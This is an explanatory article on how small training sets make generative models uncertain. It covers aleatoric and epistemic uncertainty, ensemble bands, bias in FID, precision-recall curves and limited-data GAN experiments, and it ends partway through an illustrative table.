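# How limited training data makes generative models uncertain and unreliable

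## What does it mean to be uncertain about a learned distribution?

A generative model is a computer program that trains on a finite collection of examples (the training set), such as sentences, photographs or simulated particle collisions, and then produces new ones. The training examples come from a probability distribution in which, for instance, some sentences are common, others are rare, and most strings of letters never occur. Nobody can write this distribution down. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network's own distribution fits the training set, and the model then generates new examples by drawing samples from this learned distribution.

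*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the best-known families of generative models differ in representing the distribution. Language models work through a text from left to right and give a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A normalizing flow passes random noise through a chain of invertible transformations, which lets one compute the exact probability of any output. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no formula for that probability. Its generator turns noise into samples while a second network tries to tell them from real data, and each improves against the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples, then generates by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. For this it needs the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which points towards more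 probable values.

Ideally, training would minimize some distance between the learned distribution and the true one. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities over real data. Since the true distribution is unknown, developers instead minimize the average of −log p(x) over the n training examples, where p is the learned distribution. That average depends on which examples are in the training set, especially when n is small, and so does the distribution that fits best. Even for one fixed training set, many distributions may fit about equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this for classifiers with several boundaries that separate the same labelled points and disagree only where there are no points. Similarly, distributions that fit the same training examples can disagree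 where there are no examples.

Suppose that a tenth of all real values fall in one bin of a histogram, so the bin's true probability p is 0.1. The share of n independent examples that land there has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth over repeated samples) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 0.3/√n, or 0.03 for 100 examples and 0.003 for 10,000. With 100 examples, the observed share could easily be 0.07 or 0.13, and a model that has learned either figure has fitted its own training set well. Drawing more samples from the model does not help, because a million draws from a model that has learned 0.13 will reproduce 0.13 very precisely.

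A real generative model has a similar problem in every bin of a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost all the bins contain no training examples. The probability the network assigns to these empty bins depends on the network's architecture, training and random starting point.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing being modelled, such as whether the next value lands in the bin. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which distribution is right, such as whether the bin's probability is 0.07 or 0.13. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data would remove. More data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model predicting the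 flip of a fair coin, where no amount of extra training data would improve on 50%. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that anyone who knew the true distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, however random the outcomes.

The law of total variance makes the split exact. Let θ stand for one model picked at random from all the plausible ones, and y for a sample from that model. Then

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ]).

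The first term of the sum is the average spread within each model, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The second is the spread of the models' means, which is the epistemic part. In practice, researchers approximate "all the plausible models" with an ensemble of several models trained for the same task with different random starts, different subsets of the data, or both.

In an ensemble of three models whose distributions have means 0, 1 and 2 and variance 1 each, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average of the three variances, which is 1. The epistemic part is the variance of the three means, which is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The total, 5/3, is the variance of samples drawn by picking a model at random each time. If much larger training sets brought all three means to the same value, the total would fall to 1, and more data would not reduce it further.

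Dividing by three treats these models as the whole population. If they are instead a sample of the models the training procedure could have produced, this underestimates disagreement on average, by a factor of (S − 1)/S for S independent models. For this reason, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, multiply their measures of disagreement by S/(S − 1), which would turn the 2/3 into 1. With small ensembles, the choice of divisor noticeably changes the measured disagreement.

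The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters more for generative models than elsewhere, because they are meant to produce varied outputs. A face generator that turns a thousand draws of noise into a thousand different faces is working as intended, and the variety is not a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to a single denoising step. The aleatoric term comes from the fresh noise added at each step, whose size is fixed regardless of the network's parameters. The epistemic term is how much the denoised result would change if other plausible parameters replaced the current ones. People often use the spread of the finished samples as a proxy for uncertainty, but that spread mixes the two terms.

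Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a small example with two kinds of input, 0 and 1. A single hidden coin flip decides the label of every input of kind 1, while each input of kind 0 gets its label from its own independent flip. If all the training data are of kind 0, the uncertainty about kind 1 stays at one full bit however many examples there are. A single example of kind 1 removes it. A small training set often has gaps like this, which more data from the same source would never fill.

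Whether uncertainty counts as "irreducible" also depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the example of a die roll, which is random only for someone who does not track the die's motion. Radioactive decay, by contrast, is random for everyone under standard quantum mechanics.

### Uncertain about what?

Uncertainty in a generative model can concern any of three objects, which Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) distinguish in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*. They find that most existing work deals with individual outputs.

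The narrowest kind of uncertainty is about a single generated sample, such as whether a particular reconstructed scan or forecast is right. One way to express it is with an interval around each pixel.

We can also be uncertain about the learned distribution as a whole, which might have been different with another training set of the same size or another random start. For the histogram, an error bar on every bin expresses this uncertainty. Good samples do not rule it out. A generator might produce flawless faces but only half as many old ones as it should, and inspecting the faces one at a time would not reveal the error. Morales and colleagues also list the network's parameters as something to be uncertain about, but these matter here only through their effect on the distribution, since very different parameters can define the same one.

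The last object is the measured distance between the learned and the true distribution, which is the score reported in results tables. For images the usual score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that FID is computed by passing real and generated images through a pretrained network, Inception-V3, fitting a Gaussian to each set of features, and measuring the distance between the Gaussians. Lower is better. A single number cannot distinguish poor images from a lack of variety, as *CADMA* (2026) also points out. Precision and recall measure the two separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that look real, meaning that they fall within the region that real data occupy. Recall measures how much of the real variety the model generates, as the share of real samples that fall within the region that generated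 data occupy. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) notes that both can reach their maximum even when the two distributions are quite different, as long as they cover the same region, so the generator with too few old faces could still get perfect scores.

Morales and colleagues define the uncertainty of such a score as its variance over training runs with different random starts. This is useful for comparing models, as in their experiment with precision and recall on shrinking training sets, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the distribution itself. If one model learns a probability of 0.07 for the earlier bin with true probability 0.1, and another learns 0.13, both are off by 0.03. Their measured distances have zero variance, even though the learned probabilities differ by almost a factor of two.

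### Variance and bias

So far we have used disagreement between models to estimate their error, but this fails when the models share a mistake. Disagreement measures variance, which is how much models scatter around their average when the training data or the random start changes, but not bias, which is how far that average is from the truth.

Suppose the true mean in the example of the three models is 1. The average squared error of their means is then 2/3, which equals the epistemic part computed above, so the models' disagreement correctly measures their error. Now suppose the true mean is 5. The squared errors are 25, 16 and 9, with an average of 16⅔, of which 16 is squared bias and 2/3 is variance. The models disagree by the same amount in both cases, so we cannot tell from their disagreement that the average squared error is 25 times as large in the second.

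Bias has several sources. Haußmann and colleagues single out the limits of the model family. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, some error remains even with infinite data and perfect training. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), who argue in *Position* that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, emphasize regularization more, meaning the constraints that keep a network from fitting the noise in a small dataset. Learning from few examples is hardly possible without regularization, but it biases all members of an ensemble in the same direction. A shortage of data can therefore increase bias as well as variance.

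They show the effect on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right. An ensemble of neural networks missed the oscillations. Its epistemic estimate stayed low there because the members all missed them and so agreed with one another. The aleatoric estimate rose instead, because the networks also fit a noise level, which increased to account for the error. A reader of the output would have wrongly concluded that the data were noisy and the model was sound.

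For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define epistemic error as a model's average loss minus the part due to real unpredictability in text. Pooling the predictions of an ensemble removes some of that error, which they call the visible portion, and the error that remains is the invisible portion. Both shrink as models grow. In one family of open models trained on a standard collection of web text, their fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters cut the visible portion by about 31% and the invisible portion by about 42%. Disagreement among the ensemble's members therefore captures a larger share of the error in larger models, but never all of it.

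An ensemble can also miss part of the variance. The usual kind, the deep ensemble, trains every member on the same data and varies only the random start and the order of the examples. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member deep ensemble with 200 models, trained from ten random starts on each of 20 fresh datasets. The ensemble's spread reflected the random starts but not the variation between datasets, which is large when the training set is small. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to the method and reports that the randomness of training appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty. Both findings can hold, because an ensemble can capture most of the uncertainty and still miss the variation between datasets, and the proportions may well shift with the amount of data.

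Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates as lower bounds. This is a sensible default, but the bound doesn't always hold. Young proves that when models fit their training data exactly, their spread can depend on the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses, and can be above or below the true epistemic uncertainty.

### Bands, coverage and calibration

Researchers usually show how much an ensemble's members disagree by drawing a confidence band. At each point of a curve or histogram, the band covers the range containing a stated share of the members' results. For instance, Morales and colleagues shade the region between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which contains the middle 80%.

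In statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, each with a freshly drawn dataset. The share of repetitions in which it does so is its coverage. An interval is calibrated if its coverage equals the stated level, overconfident if the coverage is lower, and conservative if it is higher. An 80% band built from an ensemble contains 80% of the models by construction, but how often it contains the true value has to be tested. *Retrainable physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling of sintering across material systems* (2026), which models how heated powders fuse, uses bands that extend three standard deviations either side of the average of five networks. For a normal distribution that would suggest 99.7% coverage, but the paper presents the bands as a description of disagreement among the networks and claims no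 coverage. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that ensemble members that converge to similar solutions give a narrow band even when their shared prediction is wrong.

A constant bias reduces an interval's coverage more as the training set grows. Suppose a model smooths the distribution slightly, adding 0.01 to every estimate of the histogram bin's probability, whatever the training set. With 100 examples, a 95% interval extends about 0.059 either side of the estimate. The variance is large enough to hide the bias, and the interval still contains the true value in about 94% of repetitions. With 10,000 examples, the interval extends only 0.006 either side and contains the true value less than 10% of the time. The larger training set still gives a much better estimate, but its interval is much too narrow.

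## What happens when the training set is made smaller?

The most direct way to see the effect of limited data is to train the same kind of model many times on datasets of different sizes and compare the results. Morales and colleagues did this for a 2025 workshop paper, using an artificial problem small enough that they could train 30 models at each dataset size.

Morales and colleagues used real data made up of points in a plane, grouped into eight Gaussian clusters spaced evenly around a ring of radius 5. Each cluster has a different spread, and every point lies within about three standard deviations of its cluster's centre. The generator is a small diffusion model with four residual blocks, each a pair of layers that adds its output to its input. They made four datasets, trained on half of each and held out the other half for evaluation, which gave training sets of 10,000, 7,500, 5,000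 and 2,500 points. At each size, they trained 30 models, each from a different random start.

In two dimensions, plotting samples is enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but comparing 120 models requires a measurement. Morales and colleagues used a precision-recall curve, which gives more information than the two single numbers described earlier.

### How to build a precision-recall curve

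Suppose a fifth of real faces are old but only a tenth of generated faces are. The precision-recall curve shows this error because, unlike the single-number versions of precision and recall, it depends on how common each kind of face is.

Suppose 100 real faces include 20 old and 80 young ones, while 100 generated faces include 10 old and 90 young ones. If we keep all 10 old generated faces and 40 of the young ones, we have 50 faces with exactly the real mix. Half of the generator's output matches the whole real distribution, so precision is 0.5 when recall is 1. We could instead keep all 100 generated faces and discard real ones until the mixes match. That would leave 80 young and about 9 old real faces, so recall is 0.89 when precision is 1. The overlap of the two original sets, 10 old and 80 young faces, gives a point between these two, where precision and recall are both 0.9. A perfect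 generator would have precision 1 at every recall, so the area under its curve would be 1.

In general, let p(x) be the real probability of an outcome x and q(x) the generated one, and let λ be a positive number that sets the trade-off. The curve consists of the points

precision(λ) = Σ min(λp(x), q(x)), recall(λ) = precision(λ)/λ,

where the sum runs over all outcomes and becomes an integral for continuous data. For the faces with λ = 1, the sum is min(0.2, 0.1) + min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.9, as before.

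With real data we have only samples and know neither p nor q. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, linked the curve to the errors of a classifier that tries to tell real samples from generated ones. Precision at λ equals the smallest value that any classifier can achieve for

λ × (share of real samples it calls generated) + (share of generated samples it calls real).

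For the faces with λ = 1, the best classifier that uses only age labels every old face real and every young face generated. It mislabels 80% of the real faces and 10% of the generated ones, so the two error rates again add up to 0.9. The sum would be 1 if the two distributions were identical, because no classifier could do better than guessing, and 0 if they had no overlap, because a classifier could then separate them perfectly.

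Nobody can search through all possible classifiers. Simon and colleagues trained a neural network for each point of the curve, which *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* describes as computationally intensive. Morales and colleagues followed a cheaper method from Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, which classifies each point by its nearest neighbours:

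1. Put some of the real and generated samples into a common pool and set the rest aside as test points.
2. For each test point, find the k nearest samples in the pool and count how many are real and how many generated.
3. Call the test point real if γ times the number of real neighbours is at least the number of generated ones. The threshold γ makes the classifier more or less willing to answer "real".
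4. For a given λ, try all values of γ and keep the smallest weighted sum of errors. This is the precision, and dividing it by λ gives the recall.
5. Repeat for many values of λ. Small values give the end of the curve where recall is highest, and large values give the end where precision is highest.

Earlier metrics of this type used the same samples for the pool and for the test, which made the classifier look better than it was and the estimated precision too low. With separate test points, Sykes and colleagues note, the estimate is too high on average, because a nearest-neighbour classifier makes more mistakes than the best possible one and so makes the two distributions look more alike than they are. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* proves that the average estimate approaches the true precision as the number of samples increases, provided that k also increases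 but more slowly. A common choice is k proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

Each trained model now has its own curve, but the same λ gives a different recall for each model. To compare the curves, Morales and colleagues interpolated them at the same 500 evenly spaced recall values between 0 and 1. This gave 30 precision values at each recall, one per model. They plotted the mean and shaded the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves out about three models at the top and three at the bottom. They preferred percentiles to standard deviations because a few failed runs can inflate a standard deviation and push the band above 1, which is impossible for precision. Computing the curves with 250 or 1,000 points made no noticeable difference.

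### Thirty models at each size

As the training set shrank from 10,000 points to 2,500, the bands widened and the area under the curves decreased. The models varied more in how close they came to the real distribution, and on average they were further from it. Morales and colleagues plot both trends but give no figures for the widths or areas, so their results indicate the direction of the effect but not its rate.

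The drop in average precision may by itself explain some of the wider spread between models. Precision cannot exceed 1, so models that average close to 1 can differ only slightly, while a lower average allows larger differences.

A perfect generator's curve stays at 1, so the bands move away from that curve as they widen, and they are not meant to contain it. A narrow band also doesn't mean that the learned distributions agree, because models that neglect different clusters can have almost the same curve.

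It is unclear which part of the epistemic uncertainty the experiment captured. The paper says the 30 models had different random starts, but not whether they shared one subset of the data or each received a fresh one. Its definitions hold the training set fixed and vary only the starting point, which suggests a shared subset. If so, the bands leave out the variation between datasets, which Jiménez and colleagues found missing from deep ensembles. The wider bands would then mean that training on few examples is more sensitive to the random start, and the full uncertainty due to limited data would probably be larger than the bands indicate. The comparison between sizes would also depend on which four subsets happened to be drawn.

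A second weakness, which is easier to fix, is that the evaluation set shrank with the training set, from 10,000 points to 2,500, because each dataset was split in half. A curve estimated from fewer points is noisier, so some of the extra width may come from the measurement. Smaller samples also change the measurement's bias. If Morales and colleagues used separate test points, as Sykes and colleagues recommend, smaller samples should make the estimates more favorable, so the area fell despite the bias. Otherwise, the bias would exaggerate the fall. Morales and colleagues do not specify which method they used. Because the data are artificial and easy to generate, they could have removed the problem by using 10,000 fresh evaluation points at every size.

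The models trained on smaller datasets may also have received less training. The four-block models in the main experiment trained for 15,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. If "the same procedure" for the smaller datasets included the same number of epochs and batch size, the models with 2,500 examples received a quarter as many parameter updates. This probably matters little after so many passes, but the paper doesn't rule out an effect.

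Finally, 2,500 points is a fairly large training set for this problem. If the eight clusters are equally common, each contains about 310 points, and the standard error of a cluster's share is √(0.125 × 0.875/2,500), or about 0.007. The training set alone therefore determines each cluster's weight to within roughly 5% of its value. By contrast, a colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels is a point in 196,608 dimensions, and no practical number of photographs could fill that space as densely as 2,500 points fill a ring. For images, the nearest-neighbour curve also depends on which pretrained network is used to compute the distances, as Morales and colleagues acknowledge.

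### Depth changes the bands too

In the companion experiment, Morales and colleagues kept 10,000 training points and varied the number of residual blocks. The bands were narrowest with two and four blocks and wider with one and eight. A few of the one-block models had very good curves, so the small network could apparently represent the distribution, but training often failed to find a good solution. They suggest that the small network's loss surface (the training error as a function of the parameters) is fragmented, so that many runs get stuck, and that the eight-block network overfits, but they measured neither effect. The amount of data was the same throughout, so a wide band need not indicate a shortage of data.

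They also compared the models with two and four blocks at each of the 500 recall values, using a paired t-test with a significance level of 0.05. The models with four blocks were significantly better at 221 of these values (44.2%).

The 221 significant results are weaker evidence for an effect of depth than they seem. Even if depth made no difference, 500 tests at this level would produce 25 significant results on average. Precision at one recall is also almost the same as precision at the next, so one chance difference can make a long stretch of the curve significant, and the 221 results amount to far fewer independent findings. The pairing of two-block models with four-block models is arbitrary, so the outcome depends somewhat on the order in which the models are listed. The four-block models also trained for 15,000 epochs and the two-block models for only 10,000, although longer training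 reportedly brought no noticeable improvement.

Morales and colleagues acknowledge the problem of multiple tests and mention permutation tests as a safer method. One could shuffle the labels "two blocks" and "four blocks" among the 60 curves many times and count how often chance makes 44.2% of the curve significant. This would test the curve as a whole instead of testing 500 parts of it separately.

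### Fewer photographs

The best-known experiment on real images is older and used GANs. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained a version of StyleGAN2, then a leading face generator, on random subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. They drew a new subset, a new order of examples and a new random start for every run, so their results include the variation between datasets that may be missing from the ring experiment. They compared the generated images with all available real images, which kept the reference set the same size throughout.

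With fewer images, FID fell at first as the generator improved, then rose as it got worse. The smaller the training set, the earlier the rise began. The cause was the discriminator, the network that judges whether images are real or generated. With few real images to learn from, it became increasingly confident about the ones it had seen, and its outputs for real and generated images moved apart until they hardly overlapped. When Karras and colleagues tested it on real images held out of training, its outputs increasingly resembled those for generated images. By then it was recognizing the training images instead of judging realism, so its feedback no longer helped the generator. A smaller discriminator did not prevent this and generally made the results worse.

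The supplement to *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* gives FID and recall for the best model at each of four training set sizes. The largest set consists of the 70,000 faces and their mirror images. Recall is given as a single number rather than a curve.

| Training images | FID, no augmentation | Recall, no augmentation | FID, adaptive augmentation | Recall, adaptive augmentation |
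|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 | 3.54 | 0.452 | 3.79 | 0.440 |
| 30,000 | 11.40 | 0.258 | 5.40 | 0.354 |
| 5,000 | 43.72 | 0.010 | 10.78 | 0.185 |
| 2,000 | 76.61 | 0.000 | 15.76 | 0.135 |

Without augmentation, FID was more than 20 times as high with 2,000 training images as with 140,000, and recall fell to zero. Even with 5,000, the models missed nearly all of the variety in the real images.

Without augmentation, the standard deviation of FID over three runs was 0.10 with 140,000 images, 0.48 with 10,000 and 2.31 with 2,000. As in the ring experiment, less data produced more spread in absolute terms. But the average FID rose from about 3.7 to 79 over the same range, so the spread stayed at roughly 1.5% to 3% of the average. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, but the models clearly failed to almost the same degree every time. Judging reliability by how closely the scores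 of repeated runs agreed would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

This does not prove that the runs shared a bias, since models that make different errors can have the same FID. The spread also depends on the architecture. About half of the runs with BigGAN, another GAN, failed to converge, while some of the others gave quite good results.

### How far augmentation repaired the damage

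The usual remedy for overfitting is augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or recoloured photographs. An image classifier trained this way learns to ignore rotation and colour, but a GAN learns to generate rotated and recoloured photographs, an effect known as leaking.

Karras and colleagues avoided leaking by altering every image the discriminator received, whether real or generated. The generator then succeeds when its images match the real ones after both have gone through the same random alterations. This works only if different distributions remain different after the alterations. If T is the effect of the alterations on a distribution, x is the generated distribution and y is the real one, training aims for Tx = Ty. This guarantees x = y only if T is invertible, meaning that one could in principle recover the original distribution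 from the altered one.

Random quarter turns show when the condition holds. Suppose all real faces are upright and the procedure turns every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. A quarter of the resulting images then have each orientation, and the shares would be the same if the generator made all its faces upside down. But if the procedure turns only 80% of images at random and leaves the rest alone, 40% of the resulting images are upright and 20% have each of the other orientations. The generator has to make upright faces to match these shares. In experiments, leaks were unlikely as long as the probability of each alteration stayed below about 0.8.

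The best probability of altering an image depends on the amount of data. Strong augmentation helped most with 2,000 images and did harm with 140,000. Karras and colleagues therefore adjusted the probability automatically during training. They tracked the average sign of the discriminator's outputs on training images, which is 0 when half are positive and 1 when all are. They raised the probability when this average was above 0.6, meaning that the discriminator gave positive outputs to more than 80% of training images, and lowered it when the average was below 0.6.

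With this method, results no longer got worse as training continued, whatever the size of the training set. With 2,000 images, augmentation removed 83% of the increase in FID but restored only 30% of the lost recall. With 5,000 images, the figures were 82% and 40%. The generated faces looked convincing long before they were as varied as real ones, so comparing FID alone would have missed much of the remaining loss of variety.

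At the smallest sizes, FID stops being informative for another reason. A small sample of images differs from the full collection by chance, and a model that reproduces the sample perfectly still inherits the difference. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of an imaginary generator that outputs its training images. With 20,000 or more images, this score was negligible, but with 2,000 or fewer it made up most of the total. On 1,000 faces, the augmented model had the same FID as the copier. FID also does not distinguish such copying, called memorization, from real learning.

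Augmentation makes better use of existing images, but it adds only what the developer already knew, such as the fact that a mirrored face is still a face. It cannot add a kind of face missing from the training set. Karras and colleagues themselves advise collecting a large, good set of real images first and using augmentation only to fill gaps.

### Borrowing from a larger dataset

Another way to cope with few images is fine-tuning, or transfer learning, in which a model already trained on many other images continues training on the small set. Karras and colleagues tried it with 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum. They measured the results with the kernel inception distance (KID), an alternative to FID whose average does not depend on the number of images. In thousandths, the KID was 35.66 for a model trained from scratch without augmentation. Starting from a model of photographed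 faces reduced it to 3.16, augmentation alone to 2.41, and both together to 0.81.

The gain from fine-tuning depends on what the earlier model learned. For images of breast cancer tissue, starting from the same model of faces reduced the KID from 89.76 to 18.07 without augmentation. But with augmentation, the model trained from scratch did slightly better than the fine-tuned one, with a KID of 2.88 against 3.36. The model of faces was apparently of little use here once augmentation had stabilized the training. In other tests with faces, cats and dogs, the variety of the earlier training set seemed to matter more than its resemblance to the new one.

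Fine-tuning also changes what the uncertainty is about, because where the small training set has no examples, the fine-tuned model's output comes from the earlier data. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes a comparison of fine-tuning methods in which some kept the variety of the earlier images but matched the new kind of image less well, while others matched it but lost most of the variety. In either case, an ensemble fine-tuned from one common model would share that model's tendencies, and its members could agree closely even where the new data contain no information.

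Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making images, and a pretrained one can learn to skip unnecessary computation from few images. *DyDiT++* (2025) modifies a diffusion model that has already learned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that it needs less computation, then fine-tunes it on ImageNet again. The original model's FID was 2.27. After fine-tuning, the modified model's FID was 2.12 with all of ImageNet, 2.13 with a random tenth and 2.31 with a random hundredth. Because the fine-tuning only taught the model to skip unnecessary computation, the experiment doesn't show how many images a model needs to learn the distribution.

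*Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) comes closer to a real test, comparing diffusion models trained on all of a collection of celebrity faces with models trained on half of it. The standard model had similar FID scores on the two sets (29.68 and 32.20), as did the models with fewer connections. However, each score comes from a single run, so the difference of 2.5 may be no larger than the difference between two runs on the same data. Halving a dataset is also a mild change compared with the cuts that ruined the GANs.

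### A hundred images, or one

Much of the research on limited data uses far smaller sets. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) tests its method on collections such as 100 pictures of pandas, 160 of cats and 389 of dogs. According to De Mitri and colleagues, GANs trained from scratch on fewer than 100 images overfit drastically even with augmentation, and may collapse to a few kinds of output. Evaluation also becomes difficult, because if the 100 training images are also the reference set for FID, a generator that copies them gets a nearly perfect score.

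For diffusion models, *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025) groups the existing remedies into the same two types, fine-tuning and augmentation, and proposes another. This method trains a model on the few images available, generates new ones, corrects them, adds them to the training set and repeats. The correction is necessary because early models can produce samples that drift from the real data, and later rounds would learn from these errors.

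At the extreme, a model can learn from a single photograph. SinGAN, which De Mitri and colleagues describe in their survey, does this by treating the photograph's many overlapping patches, at several scales, as training examples. It can then produce new arrangements of the same sky, trees or stones. The photograph contains enough patches for the model to learn their distribution well, but the model's varied output contains no information about how other pictures of the same kind would differ.

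## How much of the measured spread comes from the test itself?

The same model can get slightly different scores in repeated evaluations, because each one compares a finite set of generated samples with a finite set of real ones, and the score depends on which samples are used. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) calculated the FID of several trained GANs 50 times each, using 50,000 newly generated images each time. StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, scored 4.33 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

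If the evaluations by Karras and colleagues were about as noisy, measurement noise made up roughly a sixth of the variance among their three models trained on 140,000 faces. The models trained on 2,000 faces differed much more, so the same amount of noise would make up very little of their variance.

Morales and colleagues define the total evaluation uncertainty as the variance of the measured score when both the model and the samples can change. Let D be the measured distance, θ the random start, X the real samples and Y the generated ones. Then

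U_total = E_θ[E_{X,Y}[D²]] − (E_θ[E_{X,Y}[D]])².

The inner expectation averages over the samples for one trained model, so it covers the noise of the test. The outer expectation averages over random starts, so it covers differences between models. The law of total variance splits the result into these two parts:

U_total = E_θ[Var(D | θ)] + Var_θ(E[D | θ]).

The first term is the average noise for a fixed model, and it approaches zero as the number of evaluation samples grows. The second term is the variance between the models' average scores, which remains even with unlimited samples.

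The formula has no separate expectation for the training set. Morales and colleagues use one symbol for both the training examples and the real samples in the evaluation, although their experiment kept the two separate. To include the variation between training sets, the outer expectation has to average over training sets as well as random starts.

### Why FID is too high

Repeating an evaluation shows how noisy a score is, but not whether it is too high or too low on average. FID is too high, and more so with fewer images. Its formula is

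FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2)),

where μ_r and μ_g are the means of the 2,048 Inception features for real and generated images, C_r and C_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

A perfect generator has a true FID of 0, but the feature means of n generated images differ from the true means by chance. FID squares these differences, so they always raise the score. A feature with variance 1 adds 1/n on average. Errors in the covariances also raise the score, and there are many more of them, because 2,048 features have about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. If all the features were independent with variance 1, an evaluation with 50,000 images would add about 0.04 through the means and 21 through the covariances. The effect on real image features must be much smaller, since StyleGAN's total score was 4.33.

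Chong and Forsyth show that for any generator the average FID from N images is the true value plus K/N, plus smaller terms. K depends on the generator, so using the same N for every model does not make the comparison fair. They trained two GANs with identical architectures, and the one with the better FID changed with N. They advise never comparing generators by FID at a finite N. This advice is justified for close results but stricter than necessary when models differ as widely as those trained on different numbers of faces.

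Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out how quickly the score's bias and standard deviation shrink when the features are Gaussian. With d features and n images, the bias can be of order d²/n, while the standard deviation is only about √(d/n) once n is larger than d. Repeated evaluations can therefore give similar scores that are all far too high. In the worst case, the bias becomes small only when n is well above d², which is 4.2 million for Inception features.

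Because the bias is nearly proportional to 1/N, one can estimate and subtract it. Suppose a model has an FID of 6 with 25,000 images and 5 with 50,000. Halving 1/N lowered the score by 1, so reducing 1/N the rest of the way to zero should lower it by another 1, to 4. Chong and Forsyth fit a line through 15 such scores to reduce the noise. Using 50,000 images, their method accurately predicted the FID that 100,000 images would give.

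The standard is still to compute FID from 50,000 images. When Chen and colleagues evaluated seven generators trained on ImageNet, the ordinary FID was in some cases noticeably higher than the corrected values even with 300,000 images. An extrapolation that also cancels the 1/N² term was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight-line extrapolation was with 50,000.

Other fields use the same distance with different features. *HistoFID* (2026), which covers microscope images of tissue, compares only scores computed from equal numbers of images, but this doesn't remove the part of the bias that depends on the model. For speech, *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation* (2026) found that the score began to settle within three hours of recordings, so the amount of data needed varies by field.

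The kernel inception distance avoids the bias. It adds the average similarity between pairs of real images to that between pairs of generated images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between real and generated images. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review of methods used in physics, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) consider it easier to interpret statistically than FID because it allows proper p-values and confidence intervals. However, Chong and Forsyth mention that it has a relatively high variance.

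### Neighbours and feature networks

A small evaluation set can make the same model look worse by FID but better by nearest-neighbour precision and recall, when these are estimated with separate test points.

More samples do not always fix this. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* points out that some published versions of precision and recall do not approach the true value even with unlimited data. One cause is a fixed number of neighbours. If the test uses three neighbours to decide whether a point looks real, the decision stays noisy however many samples there are.

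The number of dimensions is also a problem. The paper proves an error bound for a related estimator, which counts the samples within a fixed radius, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It takes roughly 10 samples to cover a line so that every point has a neighbour within about a tenth of the line's length, 100 to cover a square in the same way, and 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube. Researchers therefore compare images using features from a pretrained network, and the choice of network affects which errors the test can detect.

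*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) introduced the same kinds of defect into features from several networks, then tried to detect them with a permutation test based on the Fréchet distance. The test detected a small shift of the mean in 20 of 20 trials with one music network, 13 with Inception and 5 with another audio network. When the defect removed some of the variety but left the mean unchanged, the test detected it in at most 9 of 20 trials with any network. The sample sizes also differed, as the paper notes, which could also explain the differences between networks.

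### Separating the sources

To find out how much each source contributes to the spread, one can train models on several independent training sets, use several random starts for each set, and evaluate every model more than once, generating new samples each time. All evaluations use the same large set of real test data. The invented FID scores below come from three training sets, two random starts for each set and two evaluations of each model.

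| Training set | First random start | Second random start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 19 | 21, 23 | 20 |
| B | 23, 25 | 27, 29 | 26 |
| C | 29, 31 | 33, 35 | 32 |

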